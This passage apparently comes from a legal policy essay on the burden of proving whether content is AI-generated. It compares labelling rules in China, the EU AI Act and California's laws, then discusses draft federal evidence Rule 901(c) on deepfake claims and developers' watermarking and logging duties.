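Under China's rules, what a platform must tell readers depends on the strength of the evidence that AI made the content. If a file contains a hidden label that identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell readers that it is. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must tell readers that it may be AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform finds a visible AI label or other signs of generation, it must mark the content as "suspected" AI output.

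A label can express uncertainty, unlike a court's finding of fact. Wrongly labeling a post "suspected" also does less harm than removing it, but it still casts doubt on the writer. If a platform used the detector from the second row of the earlier table, most of its "suspected" labels would be wrong. Platforms should therefore have to check how often these labels are mistaken and give writers a simple way to challenge them.

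The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect. Deepfakes and AI text about matters of public interest also need clear labels, and chatbot users must be told they are dealing with an AI system, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. A voluntary code explains how to comply. The law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for companies that need to show they have followed the law (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

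The Act exempts text from the labelling duty if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption therefore does not depend on whether a person wrote the text. A newspaper can use its editing records to prove that it qualifies. A person who posts alone might have no evidence beyond their own statement, but the Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

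California's law puts most of the work on companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026), it covers developers whose systems have at least a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden record in AI-made images, video and audio that includes the developer's name, the system's version and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool that reads these records without revealing personal data about the user. Each violation can carry a penalty of $5,000 a day. From January 2027, large platforms must not knowingly remove the records, and from January 2028, cameras and phones must add similar records to what they capture. Utah and Washington have passed similar laws.

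California's older bot law makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. The state has to prove that the account was a bot and that its user intended to deceive. Reversing the burden would make the law easier to enforce but could harm people who have done nothing wrong. Branum cites a warning by the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo that someone accused of running a bot may have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise.

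Courts face a related problem when one side claims that a recording is fake. Under the current federal rule, whoever offers an exhibit needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has considered a two-step alternative, draft Rule 901(c), but in 2025 it held the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

Suppose a tenant has a recording of her landlord threatening her, and he claims she made it with AI. Under the draft, he would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it was fabricated with AI, so he could not force her to hire an expert just by calling it a deepfake. If he met that burden, she would have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. She could testify that she recorded him and let an expert examine her phone.

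This is a sensible way to combine the burdens, because the accuser must give a reason before anyone has to answer the accusation. It would be harder on a tenant who had received the recording anonymously. A judge could take that into account when deciding how much evidence the landlord must produce first.

### Whether developers can carry the burden instead

A developer can watermark its model's output much more easily than every human writer can prove that no model was involved. The developer may also keep logs of what its models produced. A duty to mark AI output therefore puts the burden on the party best able to meet it, as the French copyright presumption tries to do for training data. Marking could also help innocent people. An embedded record might, for example, let someone accused of possessing an illegal image prove that it was computer-made.

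Such a duty works best for pictures, sound and video. California's law does not cover text, which is harder to mark in a way that survives copying and rewording. The duty is also hard to enforce for models that people can download, because users can often switch the marking off. Investigators also cannot easily tell which developer's model produced an unmarked text. Desai and colleagues found that the best models correctly identified the company behind 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35 per cent of texts from eight other developers.

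If a school could ask every large developer to search its logs for a student's essay, a match would be good evidence against the student. Finding no match would not clear the student, who might have used a model on a home computer. Developers would also have to keep private conversations, including those about illness or legal trouble, long enough to search them. A law could reduce the risk to privacy by requiring a court order and allowing the developer to disclose only whether it found a match.

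Developer duties can also make people more suspicious of speakers. Once most cameras add a record to their photographs, people may start to doubt any photograph without one. But someone who photographs police violence may remove the record because it shows when and where they were standing, and older phones don't add one. Branum makes a similar point about personhood credentials, which can become hard to refuse once platforms give verified users more visibility. The law can require developers to mark their systems' output without allowing anyone to treat a missing mark as proof that a machine was involved.
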